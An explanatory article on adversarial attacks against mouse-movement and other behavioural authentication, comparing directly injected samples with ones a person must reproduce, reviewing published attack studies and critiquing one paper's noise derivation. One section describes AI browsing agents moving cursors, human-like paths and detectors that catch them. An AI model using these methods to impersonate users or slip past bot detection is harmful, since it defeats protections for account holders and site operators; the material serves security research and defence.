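# Adversarial samples that an attacker must reproduce imperfectly, compared with attacks fed directly to the model

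## What changes when an attack has to be performed

Behavioural authentication means checking who someone is from how they do something, such as typing, moving a mouse, walking, swiping a screen or speaking. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for government services, list keystroke patterns, mouse movements, gait and screen pressure as biometric characteristics, alongside fingerprints and faces. Unlike a password check, which happens once at login, a behavioural check can continue in the background for as long as the person uses the device.

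These systems rely on machine-learning classifiers, which make mistakes that an attacker can deliberately look for. Research on such attacks mostly assumes that the classifier receives exactly the sample that the attacker's program computes. That is a fair assumption for an image file that a program uploads, but it often fails for a mouse movement. A program may compute a movement that would pass as the victim's, but a person then has to make it, and the mouse records their actual movement, which may differ from the computed one.

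In a direct attack, the computed sample reaches the classifier unchanged. In a replicated attack, a person, a machine or an object must first reproduce a target sample, and a sensor records the copy. The discrepancy is the difference between the target and the copy. In *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024) drew roughly this distinction for mouse-based logins, where, as far as they knew, nobody had studied adversarial attacks before.

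One phrase of theirs invites a misreading. They write that adversarial samples are "collected from the attacker", which sounds as if somebody had built up a stock of samples from attackers. They mean that the sensor collects its data from the attacker while the attacker performs, just as it would from the real user. The attacker may well have gathered something too, earlier on, such as a recording of the victim to copy. That is a separate step, and an attack can include both. (Nobody performed anything in the study itself: Qin and colleagues simulated the imperfect hand with random noise.)

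### Scores, thresholds and error rates

*Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou, 2026) describes a system that verifies users by their mouse movements. The system cuts a log of time-stamped cursor positions into stretches of 125 events, turns each stretch into an image that also encodes speed, and feeds the image to a neural network with one output per enrolled user. When somebody claims to be a particular user, the system reads only that user's output, a score between 0 and 1. It can average the score over several stretches before accepting or rejecting the claim.

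The system accepts or rejects each attempt by comparing it with a threshold. People never move in quite the same way twice, so the threshold has to leave some slack, which also lets in some other people. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the legitimate user's attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. Papers usually quote the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the FAR and FRR are equal. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) summarises work by Murmuria and colleagues, who combined power consumption, touch, gestures and movement on Android phones and got an EER of 6.1% to 6.9% with 59 users. Li and colleagues' best mouse results range from 0.59%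 to 12.70%, depending on the dataset and on who plays the impostor.

The usual impostors in these tests are other users doing their own work, not trying to imitate anyone. Security standards call this a zero-effort attempt. NIST requires a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 or better against zero-effort attempts and recommends a false rejection rate under 5%. It also says that the false acceptance rate does not account for active impersonation, and gives this as one reason for allowing biometrics only together with a physical device that the user holds.

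Changing the impostor can change the error rate a lot, even when nobody is deliberately copying the victim. Li and colleagues tested this on Balabit, a dataset of ten people's remote office work. Their best equal error rate (EER) was 5.21% when the impostors were other users' legitimate sessions and 12.70% when they were sessions that the dataset labels as illegal. When the network's input was a plain drawing of the cursor's path, keeping the cursor's position on the screen instead of discarding it cut the EER from 14.84% to 7.17% against other users, but raised it from 20.67% to 23.55% against the illegal sessions. The network may have partly learned where people keep their windows, and somebody working in the victim's account would inherit that layout.

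### Adversarial examples and the budget that behaviour does not need

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This covers both attacks fed directly to the model and attacks that have to be performed. The attacker may have white-box access, knowing the classifier's structure and parameters, or black-box access, only being able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

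Most papers on defences work with a much narrower game. The attacker receives an ordinary sample x with its correct label y and may add a change δ of limited size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and ε is the attacker's budget. The budget stands in for the requirement that a human looking at the altered image should not notice anything. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls this a toy game, worth studying because it is clear and hard to win. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would strictly need an unnoticeable change, and did not find a compelling example.

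The budget matters even less to a behavioural attacker, because nobody compares today's mouse movement with how the attacker normally moves a mouse. As Qin and colleagues point out, the sample only has to pass as the user's. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five grades by what they may submit, from an indistinguishable change to any input at all, and this attacker belongs in the last grade. They give the similar example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. They add that the thief still has to carry out the attack physically, but set this aside as an orthogonal constraint. That seems reasonable for a taxonomy built around what human observers will tolerate, but the physical constraint also changes which input the attacker should aim for.

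### Where the target comes from and how it arrives

An attacker can get a target in three ways. A model can generate one, usually by searching for an input that the classifier scores highly, which requires access to the classifier or a similar enough substitute. The attacker can also record one from the victim, for instance with software that logs keystrokes, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. Or the attacker can search a collection of many people's samples for one close to the victim's.

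An attacker can reach the classifier in two ways. One is to bypass the sensor and submit data directly to the software behind it. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives examples such as a misconfigured server interface, an Android developer tool that plays back scripted input, and a tampered touchscreen component that adds its own touches. The other is to have someone or something perform in front of the sensor. NIST calls the first an injection attack and the second a presentation attack, and has different countermeasures for each. For injection attacks, it recommends that the system verify that it is connected to a known, intact sensor. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has since added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates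 digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Where a sample comes from is independent of how it reaches the classifier. An attack is direct if software sends the classifier an unaltered recording of the victim, even though no model generated the sample. If a person has to draw a generated sample by hand, the attack is replicated, and the generated sample is the target they try to reproduce. An attacker who can inject samples directly has little reason to perform them, so replicated attacks matter most where the defender has already secured the path from the sensor to the classifier.

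### What each attacker is looking for

Write s(x) for the score that the classifier gives to input x, and t for the threshold. The acceptance region A is the set of all inputs that pass:

A = {x : s(x) ≥ t}

The direct attacker needs only one point x\* in A, and a point that barely passes works as well as one that passes easily.

The replicating attacker chooses a target x\* but submits x\* + d, where d is the discrepancy. Since d differs from one try to the next, the attacker can only choose the odds:

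choose x\* to maximise P(x\* + d ∈ A)

The distribution of d depends on the attacker's skill and on x\*, because a slow straight movement is easier to copy than a fast curved one. The source of x\* also limits the attacker's options, since someone with three recordings of the victim has only three candidates, while a generative model can in principle produce anything.

Suppose the system measures a single quantity, the attacker's copies are normally distributed around the target with standard deviation 1, and the classifier accepts everything in an interval around zero.

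| Interval accepted | Target | Direct attack | Copies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 0, the centre | succeeds | 68% |
| −3 to +3 | 0, the centre | succeeds | 99.7% |
| −3 to +3 | 2 | succeeds | 84% |
| −3 to +3 | 3, on the edge | succeeds | 50% |
| −3 to +3 | 3.5, just outside | fails | 31% |

A direct attacker would see no difference between the first four rows. For the replicating attacker, the edge of the wide interval is a worse target than the centre of the narrow one, because half of all copies aimed at the edge fall outside the interval. Any attack method that looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision has this problem, because it stops just past the boundary, where even a small copying error can reverse the flip. A method that continues further into the region finds better targets, and a behavioural attacker can do this because there is no limit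 on the size of the change.

In the last row, the classifier rejects the target but accepts almost a third of the copies, because copying error can move a sample across the decision boundary in either direction. Testing only the targets can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the attack succeeds.

The same arithmetic holds for a straight boundary in any number of dimensions. If the scatter has standard deviation σ in every direction and the target lies at distance m inside the boundary, a copy passes with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker therefore wants a target that is deep inside the boundary relative to the scatter. A copy passes 50% of the time when the target is on the boundary, 84% when it is one standard deviation inside and 98% when it is two.

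The difference between narrow and wide tolerances grows when several features must match at once. If ten independent features must each fall within ±1, a copy aimed at the centre passes about 2% of the time (0.68 to the tenth power). If each must fall within ±3, it passes about 97% of the time. An attacker who can choose which features to imitate will therefore pick those where the classifier accepts a wide range of values. Qin and colleagues base their argument on this point and illustrate it with two features. The user is consistent in one, so its boundaries are close together, and erratic in the other, so its boundaries are far apart. The erratic feature is the weaker one when the attacker copies imperfectly. Qin and colleagues also argue that behavioural authenticators tend to accept a sample when only part of it matches well, so the attacker would not have to get all ten features right.

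The example understates the attacker's chances in two ways. First, it assumes that errors centre on the target, but a real imitator probably has habits that push every copy the same way, and an attacker who knows about such a habit can adjust their aim to compensate. Second, it counts only single tries. NIST allows five consecutive failures before the system imposes a delay, or ten if the system can detect presentation attacks. With five independent tries, an attacker aiming at even the target on the edge would get in 97% of the time. Real tries are surely not independent, so 97% is an upper estimate, but a modest success rate per try is still a risk when the system allows retries.

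### Why acceptance regions are larger than the user

This matters because classifiers accept much more than the inputs close to the user's own samples. Zhao and colleagues explain why with an example that also has a single feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1. All of the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everybody else's lie above it. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors on these samples, so its FAR and FRR are both zero, but it still accepts a number drawn uniformly at random from the range half the time.

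The effect can persist with many features because the classifier's acceptance region need not shrink along with the data. Real samples fill almost none of the available space when there are many features. If the user's samples cover at most half the range of each of n features, they occupy at most 2⁻ⁿ of the whole. In the face data that Zhao and colleagues used, with 512 features, the region that a user's samples span had an average volume of about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. But training penalises errors on the training samples, and most of the space contains none. The classifier can assign that empty space to the user or to the impostors without penalty, and it often assigns a large part of it to the user.

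To measure how much of the feature space a model accepts, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt authentication systems for gait, touch, face and voice, each with four kinds of classifier, and submitted a million uniformly random feature vectors to every user's model. In 9 of the 16 set-ups, the classifier accepted random vectors at a higher rate than its equal error rate (EER). The worst was a random forest for faces, which had an EER of 3% and accepted 78% of random vectors. The four touch classifiers accepted between 23% and 49%, though they were already weak authenticators, judging single swipes with EERs from 21% to 33%. For gait the excess was small. *iCTGAN* (2022), a follow-up study, puts the gait average at 16.25% of random vectors against a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 14.5% (the figures that Zhao and colleagues tabulate average nearer 15%). The random forest for voices accepted 1% of random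 vectors overall, but for one user it accepted nearly all of them.

Part of the explanation is how much the user's behaviour varies. In a simulation with 50 artificial users, Zhao and colleagues made only one user's behaviour increasingly variable. That user's FAR and FRR rose slightly, while the acceptance region grew until it approached the entire space. More variation among the other users had the opposite effect, because their samples spread over more of the space and the classifier had to tighten its boundary. These results fit the argument about consistent and erratic features, and they come from a different group with a different purpose. Classifiers that only measure the distance to a stored average of the user's samples behave differently. The one Zhao and colleagues tried, on simulated data, accepted almost no random vectors but had a higher EER.

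The 78% figure is too high for an attacker who has to perform the swipe, because Zhao and colleagues assume injection throughout, and a random list of 27 touch features need not correspond to any swipe a finger could make. They partly tested this by generating 100,000 random series of touch coordinates and passing them through the normal feature extraction. The classifiers accepted 18% to 45% of these, not far below the figures for random features. But those series still came from software, and only had to stay within rough limits on position and duration.

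The volume of an accepted region also doesn't determine how far a copy can miss and still pass. A region that fills half the space in one block has an interior where a copy can miss by a long way and still be accepted. The same volume spread over thousands of slivers would accept just as many random vectors but leave an imitator no target wide enough to aim at. The random-input results therefore establish that there is plenty of accepted space outside the user's own behaviour, but experiments with people are needed to test whether a person can land in it.

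### Two standard defences

The two defences most often discussed against direct attacks are adversarial training and defensive distillation. In adversarial training, the defender generates attack samples, labels them correctly and retrains the classifier with them included. An authenticator would learn to classify these samples as impostors. In defensive distillation, the defender trains one classifier, softens its output scores so that they express degrees of confidence, and uses them as labels to train a second classifier. The second classifier responds less steeply to small changes in the input, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out which change would help.

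Neither adversarial training nor distillation fully stops even direct attacks. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes an Android malware classifier on which adversarial training lowered the share of disguised malware that got through from 73% to 67%, while distillation helped only slightly.

Defences in this family mostly aim to keep the classifier's answer stable in a small neighbourhood around each ordinary sample, but an attacker on behavioural authentication can also use inputs far from every sample. Zhao and colleagues think it unclear whether such defences do anything about those inputs. However, their own remedy closely resembles adversarial training. They generated random vectors from a distribution that depends on the user's average, labelled them as impostors and retrained the classifier. In 14 of the 16 set-ups, the share of accepted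 random vectors fell below the FAR. For the random forest on faces, it fell from 78% to roughly zero with the FAR still at 3%. *iCTGAN* points out that they tested the remedy only against random vectors, so the evidence is narrow. It still suggests that retraining can make a classifier reject inputs far from ordinary samples when the added samples cover that region.

Qin and colleagues object that a classifier that learns to reject generated mouse movements may start rejecting the real user, because a generated movement may come very close to one the user would make. Image recognition doesn't have this problem, since an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat and the correct label is never in dispute. The discrepancy could make the problem worse, because a defender who trains on realistic copies has to label the whole scatter around each target as hostile. Where the target lies near the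 user's own behaviour, some of that scatter will be indistinguishable from the user.

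## Mouse movements generated from recordings and sent by software

Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) attacked mouse-based logins five years before Qin and colleagues did. In *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, they generated mouse movements from recordings of a victim and fed them to classifiers that verify users. Nobody had to make these movements by hand, so the discrepancy is zero in every attack and cannot explain why some failed.

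The attacker in this study has broken into the victim's computer, for instance with malware. The computer sends mouse data to a remote server, where the authenticator runs. The attacker can record how the victim moves the mouse, but never sees the classifier or learns whether it accepted anything, and so has less than black-box access. Tan and colleagues consider this more realistic, because a well-secured company would keep its authenticator out of an attacker's reach.

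### Three ways to generate a movement

The simplest attack uses histograms of how often the victim's movements start in each part of the screen and how often the cursor makes each kind of step between consecutive recorded positions. A program picks a starting point at random according to those frequencies, adds steps picked the same way, and spaces them by the victim's median time between events. The generated movement has roughly the same mix of steps as the victim's, but in random order.

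For the imitation attack, Tan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict the cursor's next position. The network starts from a single point or a short stretch of real recording, then continues the movement by taking each predicted position as its next input.

The substitute attack targets the classifier more than the victim. The attacker trains a classifier of their own to tell the victim's recordings from other people's, then takes an arbitrary movement z and repeatedly changes it:

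z ← z + ε · sign(∇ log p(z))

Here p(z) is the substitute's estimate of the probability that z came from the victim. The gradient ∇ shows whether increasing or decreasing each number in z would raise that probability, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each number by the same small amount ε in that direction. The attack succeeds only if the real authenticator also accepts the result.

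Tan and colleagues tried all three on data from the ten users in Balabit and 23 of the users in TWOS, a dataset from a competition that simulated insider threats. They used half of the data to train the authenticators and the other half to stand in for the attacker's recordings. One authenticator was a support vector machine (SVM) that worked on 64 hand-designed features of each movement, and the other was a convolutional network that read the sequence of velocities directly. Neither was very accurate, with EERs ranging from 12.5% to 29.2%, while the best system that the study cites had 10% on Balabit and 13% on TWOS.

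The table shows the percentage of movements that each authenticator accepted. A range covers several versions of the same attack.

| Source of the movements | Balabit, SVM | Balabit, network | TWOS, SVM | TWOS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms | 62 | 32 | 39 | 26 |
| Imitation | 38–54 | 55–69 | 38–39 | 39–41 |
| Substitute of a different type | 69–70 | 34–41 | 34–35 | 36–43 |
| Substitute of the same type | 92 | 82 | 67 | 59 |
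| The real user | 59 | 70 | 70 | 52 |

The last row comes from a separate test of how often each authenticator raised an alert on the user's own data. It is only roughly comparable with the other rows, because the rates for the same attack differ by up to six percentage points between the two tests.

Between 26.4% and 61.54% of the histogram attack's movements succeeded. Tan and colleagues conclude that it always did worse than the attacks that use neural networks, but their figures support this only against the convolutional network. Against the SVM, histograms beat every version of imitation on Balabit, and on TWOS they did about as well as imitation and slightly better than the mismatched substitutes. This is probably because many of the SVM's features summarise a whole movement, so steps in the wrong order can still produce roughly the right values, while the convolutional network can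 also detect the order.

Imitation clearly beat a substitute of a different type in only one of the four cases, against the convolutional network on Balabit. It did a few points better against the SVM on TWOS and much worse against the SVM on Balabit. In the remaining case the ranges overlap, although Tan and colleagues count it as a win for imitation.

Attacks worked best when the substitute was of the same type as the authenticator. The attacker in that test also had data from the same group of users that the authenticator had trained on. With the same data but a different type of substitute, the success rates were only 22% to 61%, no better overall than before. Guessing the type of classifier therefore seems to matter more than having those users' data. The mismatched substitutes accepted 85% to 100% of the movements tuned to them, but they had learned a different boundary from the authenticator's.

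Even a network that reproduced the victim's behaviour perfectly would pass only as often as the victim does, because the attacker gets no feedback from the authenticator to improve on that. On Balabit, the best imitation passed the convolutional network 69% of the time, compared with about 70% for the real user, so better imitation could have gained little. On TWOS, the imitations passed the SVM 38% to 39% of the time, compared with about 70% for the real user.

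The substitute attack has no such limit, because it searches for any movements the classifier will accept. On Balabit, the SVM accepted 92% of the attack's movements but only about 59% of the user's own. The victim's real behaviour may therefore not be the best target for an attacker who wants to be safely inside the acceptance region.

Tan and colleagues suggest catching the substitute attack by running several different authenticators and switching between them at random. On Balabit, movements tuned to the SVM set off its alerts only 8% of the time but the convolutional network's 66% of the time, a very different pattern from the real user's 41% and 30%. The contrast is weaker on TWOS, where the SVM raised more alerts on the attack (38%) than on the user (30%). An attacker might also tune each movement to several substitutes at once, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

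### Modelling error and execution error

All the failures in these experiments come from modelling error. The attacker is wrong about how the victim moves, or about what the classifier accepts, and so chooses a poor target x\*. Execution error is the discrepancy d between the target and the copy, so software that submits x\* unchanged has none, however bad its model of the victim is. A person who copies a real recording of the victim may have almost no modelling error, but they still have to reproduce the movement by hand, which can introduce execution error.

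More recordings of the victim reduce only the model's error, and practice reduces only the performer's. An experiment that reports only how many performed copies passed is therefore hard to interpret. If most of them failed, the targets may have been bad or the performers may have been clumsy. To find out, the experimenter also has to submit the targets directly and compare the two pass rates. Tan and colleagues provide the direct-submission rate for mouse movements, which is half of that comparison.

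Their success rates probably don't show how well a person with a mouse would do, especially for the substitute attack. Its ε is 0.001, with coordinates scaled so that the screen is 1 wide. If the velocities use the same scale, each FGSM step changes the speed by about 2 pixels per second on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, and the change can reverse direction from one recorded event to the next. The changes add up over many steps, but a person still seems unlikely to reproduce such a pattern by hand. A movement from the imitation network seems easier to copy, because it resembles one that a person once made. This is a guess, since nobody tried to perform either kind of movement.

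The generated movements also did not have to perform any task. Tan and colleagues removed clicks and scrolling from the data and scored each movement in isolation. A real intruder would need to move the cursor to particular buttons, which rules out many movements that would otherwise pass.

### Changes that a person could understand

In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker roughly the opposite resources. This attacker has no recordings of the victim but can submit samples to the authenticator and see whether it accepts them. The attacker also has an account and knows some other usernames.

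The attacker first distorts their own samples until the system no longer recognises them, then trains a substitute model on the accepted and rejected versions. They use LIME, a method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model around it, to find the features that count most against them. They change those features and try to log in as somebody else, repeating the process until it works. The attacker cannot choose a particular victim in advance.

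Garcia and colleagues tested one system that recognised computers by the timing of their USB connections and others that recognised faces, but none that used mouse movements. On the USB system, five of seven attackers got in as another user, after about 112 queries on average. Adding LIME reduced this to four of seven, possibly because there were few features to explain. Against three undefended face classifiers, between 40% and 100% of attackers succeeded, depending on the classifier and the version of the attack. Against Face++, a commercial face recognition service, 60% succeeded with LIME and 53% without it.

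They also retrained the face classifiers with random images and generated faces as extra classes, a form of adversarial training. This cut the success rate of one version of the attack from 80% to 7% against the SVM, but only from 100% to 93% against a random forest. NIST's limit on consecutive failures may not stop the attack, because many of the queries go to the attacker's own account, where successful logins would break up the run of failures.

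The attack is "explainable" because the attacker can see which changes matter. For USB connections, they can see which timings led to success. For faces, LIME can highlight the relevant parts of the image. In one example, Garcia and colleagues changed a single variable in the model that generated the face. This visibly altered the skin tone and mouth, and caused a previously accepted face to be rejected.

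Garcia and colleagues submitted all their samples as lists of timings or as image files, so these were direct attacks. They did not test whether a person could follow the explanations, perhaps with make-up. Someone who understands a change may still be unable to make it. USB timings, for example, depend on hardware and firmware, so a person cannot produce them by hand. Where a person can control the features, an explanation could reduce execution error by narrowing the task to a few features that have to be right.

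### Software that moves the cursor in 2025 and 2026

The malware in the 2019 study was hypothetical, but software that operates a mouse is now an ordinary product. AI browsing agents fill in forms, shop and book flights for their users. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that 38.7% of the million most popular websites received AI bot traffic in 2024 and that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of HTML traffic in 2025. Those figures include crawlers that download pages without moving a cursor, so they give only a loose idea of how common browsing agents are and don't measure how much mouse movement comes from software.

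Most of these agents do little to look human. Wang and colleagues compared seven of them with 56 students on three tasks. The students moved the pointer continuously, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to its next click target. A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour almost perfectly distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. On a task it had not been trained on, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, dropped from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Cloudflare's free bot protection fully blocked only one of the seven agents.

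A jumping pointer may not remain a reliable sign of an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished Google's agent from Anthropic's partly by mouse movement, which suggests that not all agents just jump the pointer from place to place. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes an agent framework with human-like cursor paths built in. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) rates mouse paths and keystrokes as hard for agents to fake consistently, but notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements slightly.

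A realistic mouse path may not be enough to avoid detection, because the software that sends it can leave traces. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which the model Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. A neural network trained only to separate humans from simple bots classified 39.1% of these sessions as human. When they added agents as a third class, their classifiers detected every agent session. They also detected all 600 sessions with paths from a generative model and all 524 that replayed real people's cursor paths. The agents were detectable because Playwright doesn't produce all the events that a physical mouse does.

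The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agents did other tasks, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise the task. Choudhary and colleagues checked this by removing the features most closely tied to the task, and the classifiers still detected every agent. But they tested only one automation tool and left out software that imitates a mouse at a lower level than the browser.

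Random timing doesn't seem to hide an agent for long either. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on browser actions and their timing to identify which of 14 language models was in control. F1 scores for individual models reached up to 0.96. Adding random delays between actions lowered the classifiers' accuracy, but retraining on delayed sessions restored most of it. Performance fell to near chance when the same models ran inside different agent software, so the classifiers were partly recognising the software that carried out the actions.

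These detectors try to tell whether a human is moving the mouse, or which program is, while an authenticator tries to identify the human. An authenticator that receives only cursor positions and times, as in the 2019 study, might miss much of the evidence of automation. A system that checks for both automation and identity would be harder to fool with software. Having a person move a physical mouse would avoid the traces of automation but introduce execution error.

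## Mouse movements generated by a model and repeated by a person

Qin and colleagues assume an attacker who uses software to compute a mouse movement and then reproduces it by hand with an ordinary mouse. The system checks the user once, at login, with a task of ten mouse movements in a fixed pattern, each with a prescribed start and end. It records time-stamped cursor positions and converts each movement into 160 pairs of horizontal and vertical velocities, which makes 3,200 numbers per login. A neural network then classifies the login as coming from the user or from somebody else.

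*Artificial Intelligence Meets Kinesthetic Intelligence* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset, which records 21 people doing the task at least 66 times each. Qin and colleagues used data from 18 of them to train 18 authenticators, each of which treats one person as the user and the other 17 as impostors. The remaining three play the attackers, and Qin and colleagues did not train any authenticator on their data.

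### One forged movement in ten

For each authenticator, Qin and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each position in the sequence of movements. Each generator is a small network that outputs 160 velocity pairs, which replace the movement at its position in an attacker's recorded login. The other nine movements stay as the attacker made them. The attacker keeps only the generator that gets the most logins accepted, and so has just one movement to learn.

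The attacker has white-box access, so the generators can train directly against the authenticator. Qin and colleagues concede that real attackers usually know less, but argue that a defence that works against an attacker with full access should also work against one with limited access. That doesn't always follow, since they also cite findings that defensive distillation holds up better against white-box attacks than against attacks developed on a different network.

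The reported "true positive rate" is the share of attacks that the authenticator catches, so subtracting it from 1 gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) under attack. With no defence in place, the authenticators caught 4.8% of the forged logins on average, a FAR of 95.2%. Six of the 18 accepted every forged login, and the most resistant one accepted 72.4%. On ordinary test logins, the same authenticators were right 91.3% of the time.

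One forged movement in ten was therefore usually enough, which supports the claim that these authenticators accept a login when only part of it matches well. The tables don't give the acceptance rate for the same three people's unaltered logins, so it is less clear how much of the 95.2% comes from the forged movement. An authenticator might accept strangers more often than it accepts the 17 impostors it trained on. Qin and colleagues do plot results for one user with and without the forged movement, and the authenticator performs much worse with it.

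No person performed any of the generated movements. The three attackers only did the standard login task, like everyone else in the dataset. The 95.2% success rate is therefore simulated, and it is only as realistic as the random noise used to imitate the errors of a human hand.

### An attacker who also knows the feature selector

Qin and colleagues propose a defence that places a feature selector in front of the authenticator. For each login, the selector keeps two to five of the ten movements and hides the rest. They test the defence against two kinds of attacker.

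An attacker who knows only the authenticator picks the best of all ten generators. If the selector then withholds the forged movement from the authenticator, practising that movement does not help the attacker, because the authenticator receives only movements that the attacker made in their usual way.

An attacker who also knows the selector picks only from generators whose movements the selector will keep. This leaves two generators to choose from if the selector keeps two movements, and five if it keeps five. The selector chooses again at every login, so the attacker has to check that it still keeps the movement after the forgery.

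Qin and colleagues suggest that this second attacker can also represent someone who learns several movements, because at least one of those would get past the selector. This probably underestimates such a person, because the simulation forges only one movement per login, and they could get two or three through to the authenticator together.

### Why noise in training changes the target

Each generator trains on noisy copies of its own output. Write a for the attacker's recorded login, g for the generated movement and N for the noise, which is different each time. L is again the classifier's loss, which is high here when the authenticator mistakes the attacker for the user. The generator's training aims to

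maximise the average of L(a with one movement replaced by g + N) over many draws of N

Suppose the authenticator scores one movement at 0.99 but typical copies of it at only 0.3, while it scores another movement at 0.90 and its copies at about 0.85. Training without noise would favour the first movement, but training with noise favours the second because it averages over the imperfect copies. The generator therefore shifts towards movements that the authenticator still accepts when they are copied with small errors in any direction. Expectation over transformation, a method for making physical objects that fool image classifiers, similarly averages over simulated changes such as viewing angle.

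The noise also affects which of the ten generators the attacker keeps. As in the earlier example with two features, the attacker is more likely to keep a generator if the authenticator accepts its movements over a wide range of velocities.

Qin and colleagues describe the winning movement as the easiest one to mimic. More precisely, it is the one that can be copied with the most error and still be accepted, though a person might find it awkward to make. The only goal they describe for the generators is to fool the authenticator, so nothing obvious stops a generator from producing sudden reversals that no hand could make. The noise doesn't penalise such movements either, because it depends only on average speed, not on how jagged the movement is.

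An authenticator trained only on real people's movements won't necessarily reject an impossible one, although a network can learn to spot it. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023), which introduced the method behind the feature selector, 18 people repeated a similar ten-movement task 2,437 times in total. In half of each person's logins, the researchers replaced the first 16 points of the last movement with four straight segments, each at constant speed, keeping the start and end positions of that stretch the same. A network trained on both versions recognised the altered logins with 99.78% accuracy, even though the change affected only about 1% of each login.

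### How the noise level was derived

Qin and colleagues add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every velocity value. They choose σ so that the copy would drift as far from the target as people did in an experiment on human tracking.

They begin with the error in the cursor's position along one axis, horizontal or vertical. If it is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σₚ, its average size, ignoring the sign, is

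√(2/π) · σₚ ≈ 0.8 σₚ

The cursor's position is the sum of all its velocities so far, so the velocity errors add up too. The variances of independent errors add, which means that after i samples the position error has standard deviation

σₚ(i) = √i · σ

The errors partly cancel, so the position error grows with the square root of the number of samples instead of the number itself. After 160 samples it is about 12.6 times as large as after one. The average distance over the whole movement is

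d = (0.8 / 160) · σ · (√1 + √2 + … + √160) ≈ 6.78 σ

From the tracking experiment they take the average distance between the cursor and its target to be one eighth of the average speed v:

d = v / 8

Combining the two equations gives

σ = v / (8 × 6.78) ≈ 0.0184 v

Each velocity value therefore gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1.84% of the movement's average speed.

### The missing sampling interval

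The "one eighth" is an eighth of a second, the average distance between the cursor and the target divided by the target's speed. It comes from *Handedness Matters for Motor Control But Not for Prediction* (Mathew, Sarlegna and colleagues, 2019), in which 14 right-handed people used a joystick to keep a cursor as close as possible to a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. With the right hand, the cursor was 1.98 cm from the target on average. The paper gives a speed of about 16 cm per second for a separate eye-tracking task, and the equations for the hand-tracking targets give a similar speed. Dividing 1.98 cm by 16 cm per second gives 0.124 seconds.

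The derivation adds up velocities as if each sample lasted one unit of time. A velocity becomes a distance only when multiplied by the time between samples, Δt. With that included, the average distance is 6.78 σΔt, and the noise level becomes

σ = 0.0184 v / Δt, with Δt in seconds

The published formula is correct only if the system takes one sample per second, in which case each mouse movement would last 160 seconds. Qin and colleagues don't state their sampling interval, but it must be far shorter than a second. At 100 samples per second, for example, a movement would take 1.6 seconds and the noise should be 100 times larger. The same correction applies whether the dataset stores speeds per second or per sample, because σ and v are in the same unit and any conversion cancels out.

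The published noise is visibly small even if the interval is unknown. In an 800-pixel movement with 160 samples, the cursor moves an average of 5 pixels per sample, and an eighth of that is about 0.6 pixels. The simulated attacker therefore stays within about 0.6 pixels of the target along each axis, on average, throughout the movement. If the movement takes 1.6 seconds, the cursor travels about 62 pixels in an eighth of a second. The people in the tracking experiment missed by about 64 pixels, based on the size and resolution of their screen.

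The derivation also makes a smaller mistake in the other direction. It treats the measured distance between cursor and target as the distance along one axis, but Mathew and colleagues measured the straight-line distance. If the errors along the two axes are independent and equally large, the average distance along one axis is only about 64% of the average straight-line distance. Accounting for this would reduce the corrected noise by about a third, which is a small change compared with the factor of 100.

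If the experiments used the noise described in the appendix, Qin and colleagues simulated an attacker who copies far more accurately than a person can, and their 95.2% acceptance rate is probably close to what a direct attack would achieve. Their tables don't include the acceptance rate for the exact targets, so readers can't check this.

The missing interval also makes noise affect the choice of target less. Generators trained with errors of about half a pixel need only a small margin around their targets, so they may end up with targets where a real copy would fail. The attacker may likewise have kept the movement that influenced the authenticator most, even if it left little room for error. Training for the proposed defence uses the same noise formula.

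### How a hand's errors differ from random noise

Multiplying the noise by 100 would not make the simulation realistic, because each velocity value would then have a random error nearly twice the movement's average speed, and the cursor would jerk back and forth many times a second. Independent errors mostly cancel, so they have to be very large before the cursor drifts as far from its target as it did in the tracking experiment.

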